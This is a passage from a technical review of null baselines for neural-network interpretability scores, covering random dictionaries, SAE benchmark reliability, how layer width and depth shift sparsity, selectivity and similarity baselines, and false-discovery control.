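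Shi and colleagues agree that scores can be high even when training changes the dictionary little, but they add that the rest of the SAE still learns and that the result for causal editing depends on the layer. They also cite an earlier test in which GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When researchers tried to change the model's answer by editing a few latents, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

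The scores may be too unreliable to show whether the headline gap of 0.03 is real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. For probing with one latent, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable, which is more than the headline gap. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004, so it would be worth repeating the frozen baselines with that version.

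Chanin also used an artificial SAE that returns the true features exactly, the opposite of a random dictionary. On the test that switches off latents tied to gender or another misleading cue, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this perfect one. On the same test and on targeted probe perturbation, scores fell during training when many latents were switched off. Both tests can therefore favour a worse dictionary, which weakens the earlier comparisons between trained and random language models that relied on these tests.

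Li proposes a test that random dictionaries fail. He removes one latent's contribution from a layer of an image encoder and records how the final output changes. He then does the same with the closest match from an SAE trained with another seed. The pair passes if the squared distance between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of these pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, but none of the 3,200 pairs with a random dictionary passed in any setting.

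A random dictionary has almost no chance of passing. At the layer where the latents are removed, the two contributions can meet the same criterion only if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.87. Among 6,144 random directions in these encoders' 768 dimensions, the closest match has a cosine of about 0.13. The SAEs that Li trained on Gaussian vectors are a harder test, because their dictionaries can learn from the covariance of the real activity. Only one of 5,120 pairs with these SAEs passed, so the agreement between ordinary SAEs must come from structure in the activity beyond its covariance.

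## How width changes the baseline

Baseline values depend on width for most specialisation and sparsity scores, as they do for random dictionaries, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Between a layer of 128 neurons and one of 4,096, some baseline values hardly change and others change about thirtyfold.

### What a random layer scores

Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons whose pre-activations are independent standard Gaussians, which is roughly true of a wide untrained layer. We can score either the absolute values of these pre-activations or their values after a ReLU.

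After a ReLU, the mean activity is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the mean square is $1/2$. The Treves–Rolls fraction, which is the squared mean divided by the mean square, is therefore $1/\pi = 0.32$ in a large layer. The Gini coefficient of the absolute values before the ReLU is $\sqrt 2 - 1 = 0.41$. If a share $q$ of a list is zero and the rest has a Gini coefficient of $G$, the Gini coefficient of the whole list is $q + (1-q)G$. A ReLU sets half of the entries to zero, so the Gini coefficient after it is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.41 = 0.71$.

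The inverse participation ratio (IPR) has an exact baseline. The fourth powers of $n$ Gaussian numbers add up to $3n$ on average, and the square of their summed squares averages $n(n+2)$. Because the direction of a Gaussian vector is independent of its length, the average of the ratio equals the ratio of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IPR}] = \frac{3n}{n(n+2)} = \frac{3}{n+2}.$$

The table gives baseline values calculated in this way, with corrections for small $n$.

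| Score | List | $n = 16$ | $n = 128$ | $n = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | Absolute values | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gini | After ReLU | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Treves–Rolls $a$ | After ReLU | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Hoyer | Absolute values | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Hoyer | After ReLU | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Excess kurtosis | Values with their signs | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| IPR | Absolute values | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.0007 |
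| IPR | After ReLU | 0.31 | 0.046 | 0.0015 |
| L0 | After ReLU | 8 | 64 | 2,048 |

The Cloning property explains most of this pattern. The Gini coefficient and the Treves–Rolls fraction have this property, so their baselines settle quickly as width grows. Duplicating a list halves the IPR and doubles L0, so the IPR baseline falls and the L0 baseline rises almost in proportion to width. Hoyer lies in between, because the 1 in its denominator $\sqrt n - 1$ matters less as $n$ grows. An IPR of 0.02 is slightly below the baseline for the absolute values of 128 random numbers, but 27 times the baseline for 4,096. Multiplying the IPR by $n$ removes most of the dependence on width, and the resulting baseline stays between 2.7 and 3.0 for all three widths.

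Width changes the baseline only if the measure is computed over a list with one entry per neuron. For lifetime sparsity, the list length $n$ is the number of inputs, so widening the layer has no effect on the baseline. In modular addition, researchers compute the IPR over the Fourier components of one neuron's weights, so the modulus $p$ sets the length of the list. Writing the weights as a sum of sines and cosines amounts to a rotation, and a rotated Gaussian vector is still Gaussian. For $p = 97$, random Gaussian weights therefore have an average IPR of $3/99 \approx 0.03$, whether the network has 500 neurons or 5,000.

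The formulas also assume that all neurons vary equally. In the earlier example of 1,000 dimensions, where one has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, the average IPR of Gaussian activity is about 0.56 instead of 0.003, because the large dimension usually dominates. Permuting each neuron's responses across inputs, independently of the other neurons, gives a more realistic baseline for a trained layer. This keeps the width and each neuron's distribution of activity, and removes only the coordination between neurons.

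### The chance of passing a threshold

Many papers count the neurons whose score exceeds a fixed value. For the specialisation score $S$ of Abedsoltan and colleagues, which is the cosine between a neuron's weights and the nearest cluster's plane, we can calculate how many random neurons would pass. If a weight vector points in an evenly drawn direction in $d$ dimensions, its cosine with one given plane is at least $s$ with probability

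$$(1 - s^2)^{(d-2)/2}.$$

With $K$ planes at right angles to each other, a neuron's chance of matching at least one is very nearly $K$ times its chance of matching a single given plane, provided $s$ is high enough that it almost never matches two at once. The number of dimensions $d$ is the number of inputs to the neuron, usually the width of the previous layer. The last column gives the value of $S$ that 1% of random neurons would reach.

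| Dimensions | Planes | $S \ge 0.7$ | $S \ge 0.9$ | 1% of random neurons reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 34% | 0.65% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.3% | 0.0003% | 0.73 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.00001% | practically 0 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0.7, a third of random neurons look specialised in 10 dimensions, but only about one in ten million do in 60 dimensions. A fixed threshold is therefore too lenient for very small networks and too strict for large ones. In 4,096 dimensions, chance would almost never produce a neuron with $S = 0.3$, yet such a neuron would not count as specialised. The share of specialised neurons could therefore fall as networks grow, even if the neurons moved further from their baseline.

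The matched baselines of Abedsoltan and colleagues are higher than the formula predicts. For 50 clusters in 40 dimensions and a threshold of 0.7, the formula gives about 0.014%, while their baseline for ReLU neurons is 0.93%. Theirs is higher because their null model keeps the length of each block of weights fixed, and each block in this design has only 20 dimensions. If almost all of a neuron's weight lies in the block that identifies clusters, the result depends on its cosine with one of the 50 cluster means in that block. A random direction in 20 dimensions has a cosine of at least 0.7 with one of 50 given directions about 2% of the time. The relevant $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the weights can vary under the null model, which may be much smaller than the number of inputs.

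### The best of many neurons

Widening a layer has the opposite effect on any search for the best neuron. Suppose a researcher converts each neuron's preference for a concept into a z-score, which is its distance from the baseline in standard deviations of the null distribution. If no neuron has a real preference and the scores are independent Gaussian numbers, the best of 512 neurons will have a z-score of about 3.0, and the best of 2 million about 5.0. Two million neurons is a realistic number, since *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

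The maximum grows slowly because Gaussian tails are thin. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive a general upper bound for the best of $M$ chance scores,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline value, $\sigma$ describes the spread of the null distribution and $C$ is a constant. The bound does not require the scores to be independent.

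An average over neurons does not grow with width as the best neuron's score does, so the two can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that average monosemanticity stayed similar as the number of latents in a dictionary grew, while more latents passed any given threshold.

Choosing the neuron on one set of data and scoring it on another avoids the problem. Dravid and colleagues did this with a neuron in Pythia-6.9b that responded to JavaScript. The model has about half a million neurons, so a search could easily turn up one that fit by chance. They identified the neuron on general text, then used its activity to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript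 with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected, was 0.98. A second neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript in the first dataset scored 0.09, barely more than the 0.06 for random choice. Its top examples suggest that it responds to web code more broadly.

### Controlling false discoveries

The count of significant neurons also grows with the number tested, even when none has a real preference. At a threshold of $p < 0.05$, a layer of 512 such neurons yields about 26 false positives, and a model with 2 million yields about 100,000.

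The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but makes the test stricter as networks grow. With one-sided tests, a neuron needs a z-score of about 3.7 to pass in a network of 512 neurons and about 5.5 in a network of 2 million. A neuron with a z-score of 4.5 would therefore count as selective in the smaller network but not in the larger one.

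The procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the neurons declared selective. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and declares the first $k$ neurons selective. Here $q$ is the highest acceptable rate. Suppose five neurons have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.60, and $q = 0.05$. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three neurons. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and an uncorrected test the first four.

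This threshold depends on the share of neurons that are selective, not their number, so it suits comparisons between widths. If 10% of neurons have overwhelming evidence of a preference and the rest have no preference, the threshold is about $p = 0.005$ for any large $m$. With 2 million neurons, the procedure would accept the 200,000 selective neurons and about 9,400 non-selective ones, which are 4.5% of those accepted. An uncorrected test would accept 90,000 non-selective neurons.

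Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, so correlations between neurons can break it. The guarantee still holds for some kinds of positive correlation. For arbitrary correlations, the false discovery rate can be higher by a factor of up to $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is 6.8 for 512 neurons and 15 for 2 million. Dividing $q$ by this factor restores the guarantee but makes the test depend on width again.

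Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the average over many experiments. Suppose 512 neurons form eight groups of 64 identical copies and none has a real preference. The expected number with $p < 0.05$ is still 26, but the actual number is zero in 66% of experiments and at least 64 in the rest. The expected best z-score is 1.4, the same as for eight independent neurons, rather than the 3.0 expected for 512. Gröger and colleagues note that correlation reduces the effective number of comparisons.

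Shuffling the labels can account for this if every neuron gets the same shuffle, which preserves the correlations between neurons. The number of neurons that pass the threshold in each shuffle then gives a null distribution for the real count. In the example, this distribution would include shuffles with 64 or more selective neurons, so a real count of 64 would not look surprising.

### Why wide random layers are easy to decode

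Linear probes tend to do better on wider layers, even when the layers are random. Thomas Cover gave part of the reason in 1965. Take $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions and give each one of two labels at random. The probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the labels perfectly is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For 100 points in general position, a linear classifier can separate 2% of all two-class labelings in 40 dimensions, 50% in 50, 98% in 60 and 100% in 100 or more. A linear classifier trained on a layer with at least as many neurons as training examples can therefore usually fit any labels, so its training accuracy gives no information about the layer.

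*Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) uses Cover's theorem to explain why untrained networks are strong baselines, and summarises the theorem as a statement about random projections. But the extra dimensions help only if the network produces them with a nonlinearity. If it multiplies 300 numbers by a random matrix to get 4,096, a linear classifier on the 4,096 can make only the distinctions that one on the original 300 could make. The theorem also doesn't cover performance on new examples, which needs a separate test.

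Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran such a test on sentences in *No Training Required*. They started from trained word vectors with 300 dimensions and combined them into sentence vectors using only random weights. Their simplest method multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, for instance by taking the largest value of each coordinate. They also tried an echo state network, a random recurrent network that uses word order. They trained only a classifier on the sentence vectors, and compared the results with those of two trained sentence encoders, InferSent and SkipThought. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

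| Task | Pooled word vectors, 300 dimensions | Random projection, 4,096 | Echo state network, 4,096 | InferSent, 4,096 | SkipThought, 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 81.5 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 87.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

Over ten standard tasks, InferSent beat the best random method by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought did slightly worse than that method, but it used older word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela varied the random encoders from 512 to 24,576 dimensions, performance generally rose with width, but the widest encoders seemed to overfit on a few tasks. With 24,576 dimensions, the echo state network correctly identified the type of 92.2% of questions, more than either trained encoder.

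Increasing the width made the information in the word vectors easier to extract, but it could not recover word order, which the random projection ignores. Even at 4,096 dimensions, the projection was no better than chance at detecting whether two words had been swapped. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same dimension. If a trained encoder with 4,096 dimensions were compared with a random one with 300, the effect of width would be mistaken for an effect of training.

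### Similarity between wide networks

The ratio of width to the number of inputs also affects scores that compare two networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular one. If $X$ and $Y$ are the activity of two networks on the same $n$ inputs, with the mean of each neuron subtracted, linear CKA is

$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It is 1 if the two networks arrange the inputs in the same way up to rotation and scale. One might expect 0 for unrelated networks, but Gröger and colleagues show that the baseline grows with width, to leading order in proportion to $d/n$. For independent Gaussian activity of width $d$ in both networks, a direct calculation gives about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192.

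The baseline for a score based on neighbours does not depend on width. For each input, the score is the fraction of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the inputs with the most similar activity, that the two networks share. For unrelated networks and $n$ inputs, the expected fraction is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

The difference affects the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, with $d/n$ ranging from 0.19 to 8. Raw CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ranking by performance, but the correlation fell to 0.45 after they corrected for width and for the selection of the best-matching layers. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed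 near 0.85. The change in baseline therefore explains much of the apparent convergence in CKA, but not the agreement about which inputs are neighbours.

### Units that add little

The baselines so far have treated extra neurons as new and independent, but in trained networks many of them are not. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2021) describes two kinds of unit that increase in number as networks widen. Removing *prunable* units changes the network's output little, and the activity of *redundant* units can be reconstructed as a weighted sum of other units in the same layer.

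They trained image networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the usual width. To count prunable units, they silenced random sets of units and recorded how many they could silence before 20% of the network's answers changed. To count redundant units, they took the number of units in a layer and subtracted the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in its activity.

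When the width of an untrained network doubles, the numbers of prunable and redundant units should also double on average. In trained networks, at least one of them usually grew faster. On ImageNet, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10, with and without random labels, the factors were 2.0 to 2.7 for prunable units and 2.2 to 2.6 for redundant units. If the number of redundant units grows by a factor of 2.4 per doubling, their share of all units roughly doubles between the narrowest and widest networks. The share also grew with random labels, so its growth does not show that a network has learned a rule.

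"Prunable" here applies to random sets of units rather than to single neurons. A network that spreads every feature over many neurons could tolerate the loss of a random set even though each neuron contributes a little. Redundancy affects specialisation scores more directly. If a wide network contains several near-copies of each selective neuron, the number of selective neurons rises with width without any new selectivity, and the effective number of comparisons is smaller than the number of neurons. Counting distinct concepts, as Bau and colleagues did, avoids the first problem.

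Casper and colleagues also tested whether the additional units made wide networks harder to interpret. They generated the image that most activates each unit and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, taking smoother images as a sign of interpretability. Narrow and wide networks differed in many layers, but neither was consistently more interpretable by this measure.

### Neurons that larger models share

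The most extensive recent measurements of neurons against model size come from Dravid and colleagues. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same inputs and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They called two neurons shared, or Rosetta Neurons, if each was the other's closest match. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 in both language and vision models. A language model with 50 times as many neurons therefore has about 7 to 15 times as many shared ones, so the fraction that are shared falls to between 14% and 31% of its original value.

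This count needs a null model because closest matches exist even in noise. If the correlations between two sets of $m$ neurons were independent random numbers, each would be the largest in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2m-1)$. The expected number of shared pairs would be $m^2/(2m-1)$, or about half of the neurons at any width. Dravid and colleagues found very few matches in untrained networks, with no consistent trend across sizes. A likely reason is that the neurons are correlated with each other. When many neurons have the same closest match, at most one of them can form a pair with it. Trained networks may be correlated differently, so a second control, which kept the trained models but broke the correspondence between their inputs, is more informative. The trend disappeared in that control too.

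Shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. For each neuron in the Pythia models, Dravid and colleagues computed the cosine between its output weights and the vector the model uses to predict each token. The excess kurtosis of these cosines is high if the neuron strongly promotes a few tokens. For a random direction it should be near zero at any width, so the baseline cannot explain a rise. Average excess kurtosis increased with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. In vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had a single feature in common. The proportion of neurons that passed rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the rest.

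They explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons. The importance of the feature of rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, and the network divides a limited budget, proportional to the number of neurons $N$, between features. Making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. The best allocation gives the most important features their own neurons, and the number of these features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes that $\beta$ is greater than 1, so growth slower than $N$ is not a real test of it. The prediction that shared neurons also become cleaner is a better test.

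But part of the rise in selectivity could arise because shared neurons are a smaller fraction of a larger model. If matching tends to pick out selective neurons, a smaller fraction will be more extreme. The top 20% of a Gaussian population average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 4% of the same population average 2.2. Comparing an equal fraction of the best-matched neurons at every model size would show how much of the trend remains.

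## How depth changes the baseline

Depth changes the baseline by changing the network's activity. Each random layer alters how similar the responses to different inputs are, and in an ordinary ReLU network it makes them more alike. Width affects the baseline mainly by increasing the number of values that a score summarises.

### The cosine between two inputs

Suppose two inputs have the same length and a cosine of $\rho$, and both pass through a wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases. Each neuron's two pre-activations are then Gaussian numbers with correlation $\rho$. Averaging the product of their ReLUs over the neurons and dividing by the mean squared activity gives the cosine between the layer's two responses:

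$$\rho' = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trace this formula to Cho and Saul (2009). Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

The cosine rises because a ReLU has a positive mean. Even if the two pre-activations are independent, the average product of their ReLUs is the square of the mean activity. Dividing this by the mean square activity gives a cosine of $1/\pi$, which is also the Treves–Rolls fraction of the layer. With more layers the cosine approaches 1, but slowly, because the angle eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/depth.

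### What happens to the scores

*Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (Luther and Seung, 2019) divides the variance of a pre-activation into two parts. A share $\rho$ comes from differences between neurons in their average over inputs, and the remaining $1-\rho$ comes from differences between inputs. In a deep layer, $\rho$ is close to 1, so most neurons have a pre-activation that is either far above zero on almost every input, where the ReLU leaves it unchanged, or far below zero on almost every input, where the ReLU outputs zero.

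The table gives calculated values for a wide network without biases, whose inputs have equal length and fall into many classes. Inputs from different classes are at right angles, and inputs from the same class have a cosine similarity of 0.49. All values are for pre-activations, so those in layer 1 have not yet passed through a ReLU.

| Layer | Cosine between inputs from different classes | Neurons that are on, or off, for over 99% of inputs | Variance explained by class |
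|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.07% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 26% | 24% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 50% | 16% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 70% | 9% |

The last column falls because inputs from different classes become almost as similar as inputs from the same class. Adding a constant to a neuron's responses does not change this score, so the fall reflects a real loss of class information relative to other variation.

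The growing averages also affect the class selectivity index. With 10 classes of 50 inputs each and shuffled labels, its baseline value is about 0.16 in layer 1. In layer 32, it is about 0.02 for a typical neuron that is always on, but above 0.5 for a neuron that fires on only 3% of inputs. A layer average combines both kinds of neuron with others that never fire.

Population sparsity does not change with depth. On any one input, the pre-activations in layer 32 are independent Gaussians with a common variance, as in layer 1, so the Gini coefficient after the ReLU is still about 0.71 in a wide layer. About half of the neurons are active on each input, but in layer 32 they are largely the same neurons from one input to the next.

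### When inputs do not become alike

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, give the condition under which different inputs become nearly independent instead. They wanted random networks that behave like random functions so they could state a conjecture about the limits of interpretability. The conjecture is, roughly, that when a random network has an extremely unlikely property, there is a short explanation that an efficient algorithm can check.

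Their condition is that the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and has a mean of zero when its input is a standard Gaussian number $z$. To prove this, they write $\sigma$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian. If $a_k$ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree $k$, the cosine after one layer is

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} a_k^2\, k!\, \rho^k .$$

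At $\rho = 0$ only the constant term remains, and $a_0$ is the mean of $\sigma$. If that mean is zero, inputs at right angles stay at right angles, and other inputs approach right angles exponentially fast with depth unless one is a multiple of the other. Tanh has zero mean. ReLU and GELU do not, but subtracting a constant from each gives it zero mean, and for ReLU that constant is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$.

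By direct calculation, a starting cosine of 0.50 falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 after one, two and three layers of this shifted ReLU. Inputs from the same class also become less similar. Under the assumptions of the table, class would explain less than 0.1% of the variance by layer 32, compared with 9% for the ordinary ReLU. An activation function with zero mean prevents the responses from merging, but it lowers the baseline for class information even further.

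These results describe very wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson expect that, for most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth for the outputs to be nearly independent.

Batch normalisation also prevents ReLU neurons from getting stuck on or off. Luther and Seung point out that it gives every pre-activation a mean of zero and a fixed variance over inputs, so neurons at any depth can respond to differences between inputs. An untrained or re-randomised control needs normalisation statistics computed from its own activity. If it kept the averages stored in the trained network, many of its neurons could be stuck for a reason unrelated to depth.

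### Narrow networks vary more

In a network of finite width, the overall size of the activity also varies from one draw of the weights to the next. Let $q_\ell$ be the variance of the pre-activations in layer $\ell$ on one input, given the activity in the layer before. With weights of variance $2/n$, the next variance is

$$q_{\ell+1} = q_\ell \cdot \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)^2,$$

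where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each term in the sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. The average of $q$ stays the same, but the average of $q^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + 5/n$ in each layer. The kurtosis of a Gaussian number with a random variance $q$ is $3\,\mathbb{E}[q^2]/\mathbb{E}[q]^2$, so over draws of the weights the kurtosis of a pre-activation in layer $L$ is

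$$3\left(1+\frac5n\right)^{L-1}.$$

In layer 32, the kurtosis is about 31 for a width of 64 and 3.1 for a width of 4,096. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, because this version of kurtosis does not subtract 3.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the whole distribution. They were studying why gradients grow or vanish, but the same mathematics applies to activity. In a ReLU network, the logarithm of the squared length is approximately Gaussian, with a variance of

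$$\beta = 5\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}$$

and a mean of $-\beta/2$. With equal widths, $\beta$ is five times the ratio of depth to width. For 31 layers of width 64 it is 2.4, so the median squared length is only 0.30 times the average. A few draws with very large activity make up the difference. For a width of 4,096, $\beta$ is 0.04 and the median is 0.98 times the average. Letting the width go to infinity at a fixed depth removes this effect from the theory, which makes the cosine formula a poor guide to networks that are both deep and narrow.

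The angle between two inputs also varies. Jakub and Nica show that when the angle $\theta$ is small and the layer width $n$ is large, each layer lowers the logarithm of $\sin^2\theta$ by about $2\theta/(3\pi) + 2/n$ on average, with a variance of about $8/n$. They simulated 5,000 networks of width 256, and after 30 layers a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated angles from the predicted distribution.

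The term $2/n$ means that typical angles shrink faster in narrow networks. Luther and Seung seem to find the opposite. They simulated networks with widths from 30 to 3,000 and measured the ratio of neurons' averages over inputs to their variation over inputs. This ratio was lower in narrower networks, so their inputs had merged less. Both results could be true, because the variance of $8/n$ implies that the average of $\sin^2\theta$ is larger in narrow networks even though the typical value is smaller. Luther and Seung's ratio pools 100 inputs, so it may depend mostly on the few that remain far apart.

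### Three kinds of spread

The kurtosis of 31 describes one neuron's response to one input across many random networks. It is not the kurtosis of a neuron's responses to different inputs, or of the responses of all the neurons in one network.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Scores that use this spread | Effect of depth in a random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Network, input | Gini coefficient, IPR and other scores of population sparsity | None |
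| Inputs | Network, neuron | Lifetime sparsity, class selectivity, variance explained by class | Neurons become stuck on or off, and class explains less |
| Draws of the weights | Architecture, inputs | The null distribution of any score | Results vary more, mainly in narrow networks |

Pooling pre-activations from many random networks before computing kurtosis would give a baseline of up to 31 for a population score whose true baseline is about 3. The correct method is to score each network separately and then average the scores. In each network, the random factor $q$ multiplies all of a layer's pre-activations on one input equally, and population scores are unaffected by such changes of scale. A score with a threshold in raw units, such as the share of neurons with activity above 1, is affected by them.

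Variation in the angle between two inputs is harder to remove. If the inputs start close together and pass through 32 layers of width 64, the logarithm of the angle has a standard deviation of about 1 across networks, so the angle can easily be a factor of 2.7 above or below its typical value. At a width of 4,096, it usually varies by only about 13%. Deep, narrow architectures therefore need many more random draws for a reliable baseline.

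### Attention and token similarity

In a transformer, the tokens of one text can also become more similar, because attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the context. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that a network with only attention layers makes all tokens identical if the weights are not too large. The matrix of token vectors then has rank 1, so this is called rank collapse.

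Collapse becomes faster as tokens become more alike. If $r$ measures how far the tokens are from being identical, its value after the next layer is at most a constant times $r^3$. Two factors of $r$ come from the attention weights, whose variation from token to token depends on products of differences between tokens. The third comes from using those weights to average the differences. If the constant is 1, an initial $r$ of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $10^{-8}$ after three. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, all three collapsed rapidly.

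Residual connections prevent total collapse because they give the input a path around every layer. But they don't keep tokens from becoming very similar. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, studied random transformers in which every token attends equally to all the others, leaving out normalisation and using linear layers in place of ReLU layers. If $m$ tokens start at right angles and each attention layer's output is multiplied by $\alpha$ before being added to the stream, their formulas give a typical cosine after $\ell$ layers of

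$$\frac{(1+\alpha^2)^\ell - 1}{(1+\alpha^2)^\ell - 1 + m}.$$

For 128 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the cosine similarity between tokens is 0.33 after six layers and 0.97 after twelve. Scaling the output by $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{12}$ keeps it at about 0.01 after twelve layers. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that token similarity at initialisation can approach 1 after 12 layers, and that scaling each block's output by one over the square root of the number of layers prevents this. For the original transformer design, *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep* (2023) proves that attention with its residual connection increases token similarity on average under standard initialisation.

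A network can keep tokens' identities even when the cosine between their vectors is high. Uniform attention adds the same vector to every token in the context, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. The cosine rises only because the shared part grows. This helps to explain why Heap and colleagues could still find latents for single tokens deep inside random transformers. It also means that cosine baselines depend heavily on whether one subtracts the context's mean vector before computing them.

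### Normalisation and weight scale

How much of the original embedding remains in the residual stream depends on where the transformer normalises its activity. In the pre-norm design, each block normalises only its own input, and the stream keeps growing, as in the earlier example where the embedding still made up 3% of the squared length after 32 layers. The original transformer used the post-norm design, which normalises the stream after each addition, shrinking everything already in it. If each block's output is as long as the stream it joins, the embedding's share of the squared length halves with each block, falling to about $2\times10^{-10}$ after 32 blocks.

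Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that this is not true in general, although collapse remains exponential for certain weight matrices. They also showed that rank collapses more slowly when attention is restricted to nearby or selected tokens. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) makes precise the claim that residual connections generically prevent rank collapse. For baselines, however, similarity matters more than rank. 128 token vectors can have an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and still have full rank.

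The size of the attention weights matters too. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculate token similarity layer by layer, and their predictions closely match measurements on an untrained BERT model. As the weights grow, attention changes from nearly uniform to concentrated on a few tokens, abruptly in very long contexts and more gradually in real ones. For 1,024 tokens at right angles to each other, their formula gives a threshold at a standard deviation of about 3.7 in the raw attention values. Standard initialisation gives a standard deviation of about 1, well within the nearly uniform range, but a re-randomised network with the larger weights of a trained one could cross the threshold. Its baseline may then change with depth quite differently from that of a network with standard initialisation.

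### Running the null model at every layer

It is therefore unsafe to use one layer's baseline for another. Suppose 30% of the neurons in layer 32 of a trained ReLU network are stuck on or off. Training seems to have increased the number of stuck neurons if we use layer 1's baseline of 0%, but reduced it if we use layer 32's own baseline of 70%.

Interpolating between a few layers can also give the wrong baseline. Luther and Seung measured two untrained convolutional networks. In one, the ratio of neurons' average activity to its variation over inputs grew at every layer. In the other, a U-Net with 23 convolutional layers, the ratio grew until about layer 12 and then fell sharply, mainly because skip connections brought in activity from earlier layers.

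For each layer, one should compute the score in many random networks using the same inputs. Randomising every layer up to and including the one under test shows what training in all those layers contributed to the score. Randomising only the layer under test, while keeping the earlier ones as trained, shows what its own weights contribute. In this second control, the random layer receives its input from trained layers, so the baseline can be very different from the first control's, even at the same depth.

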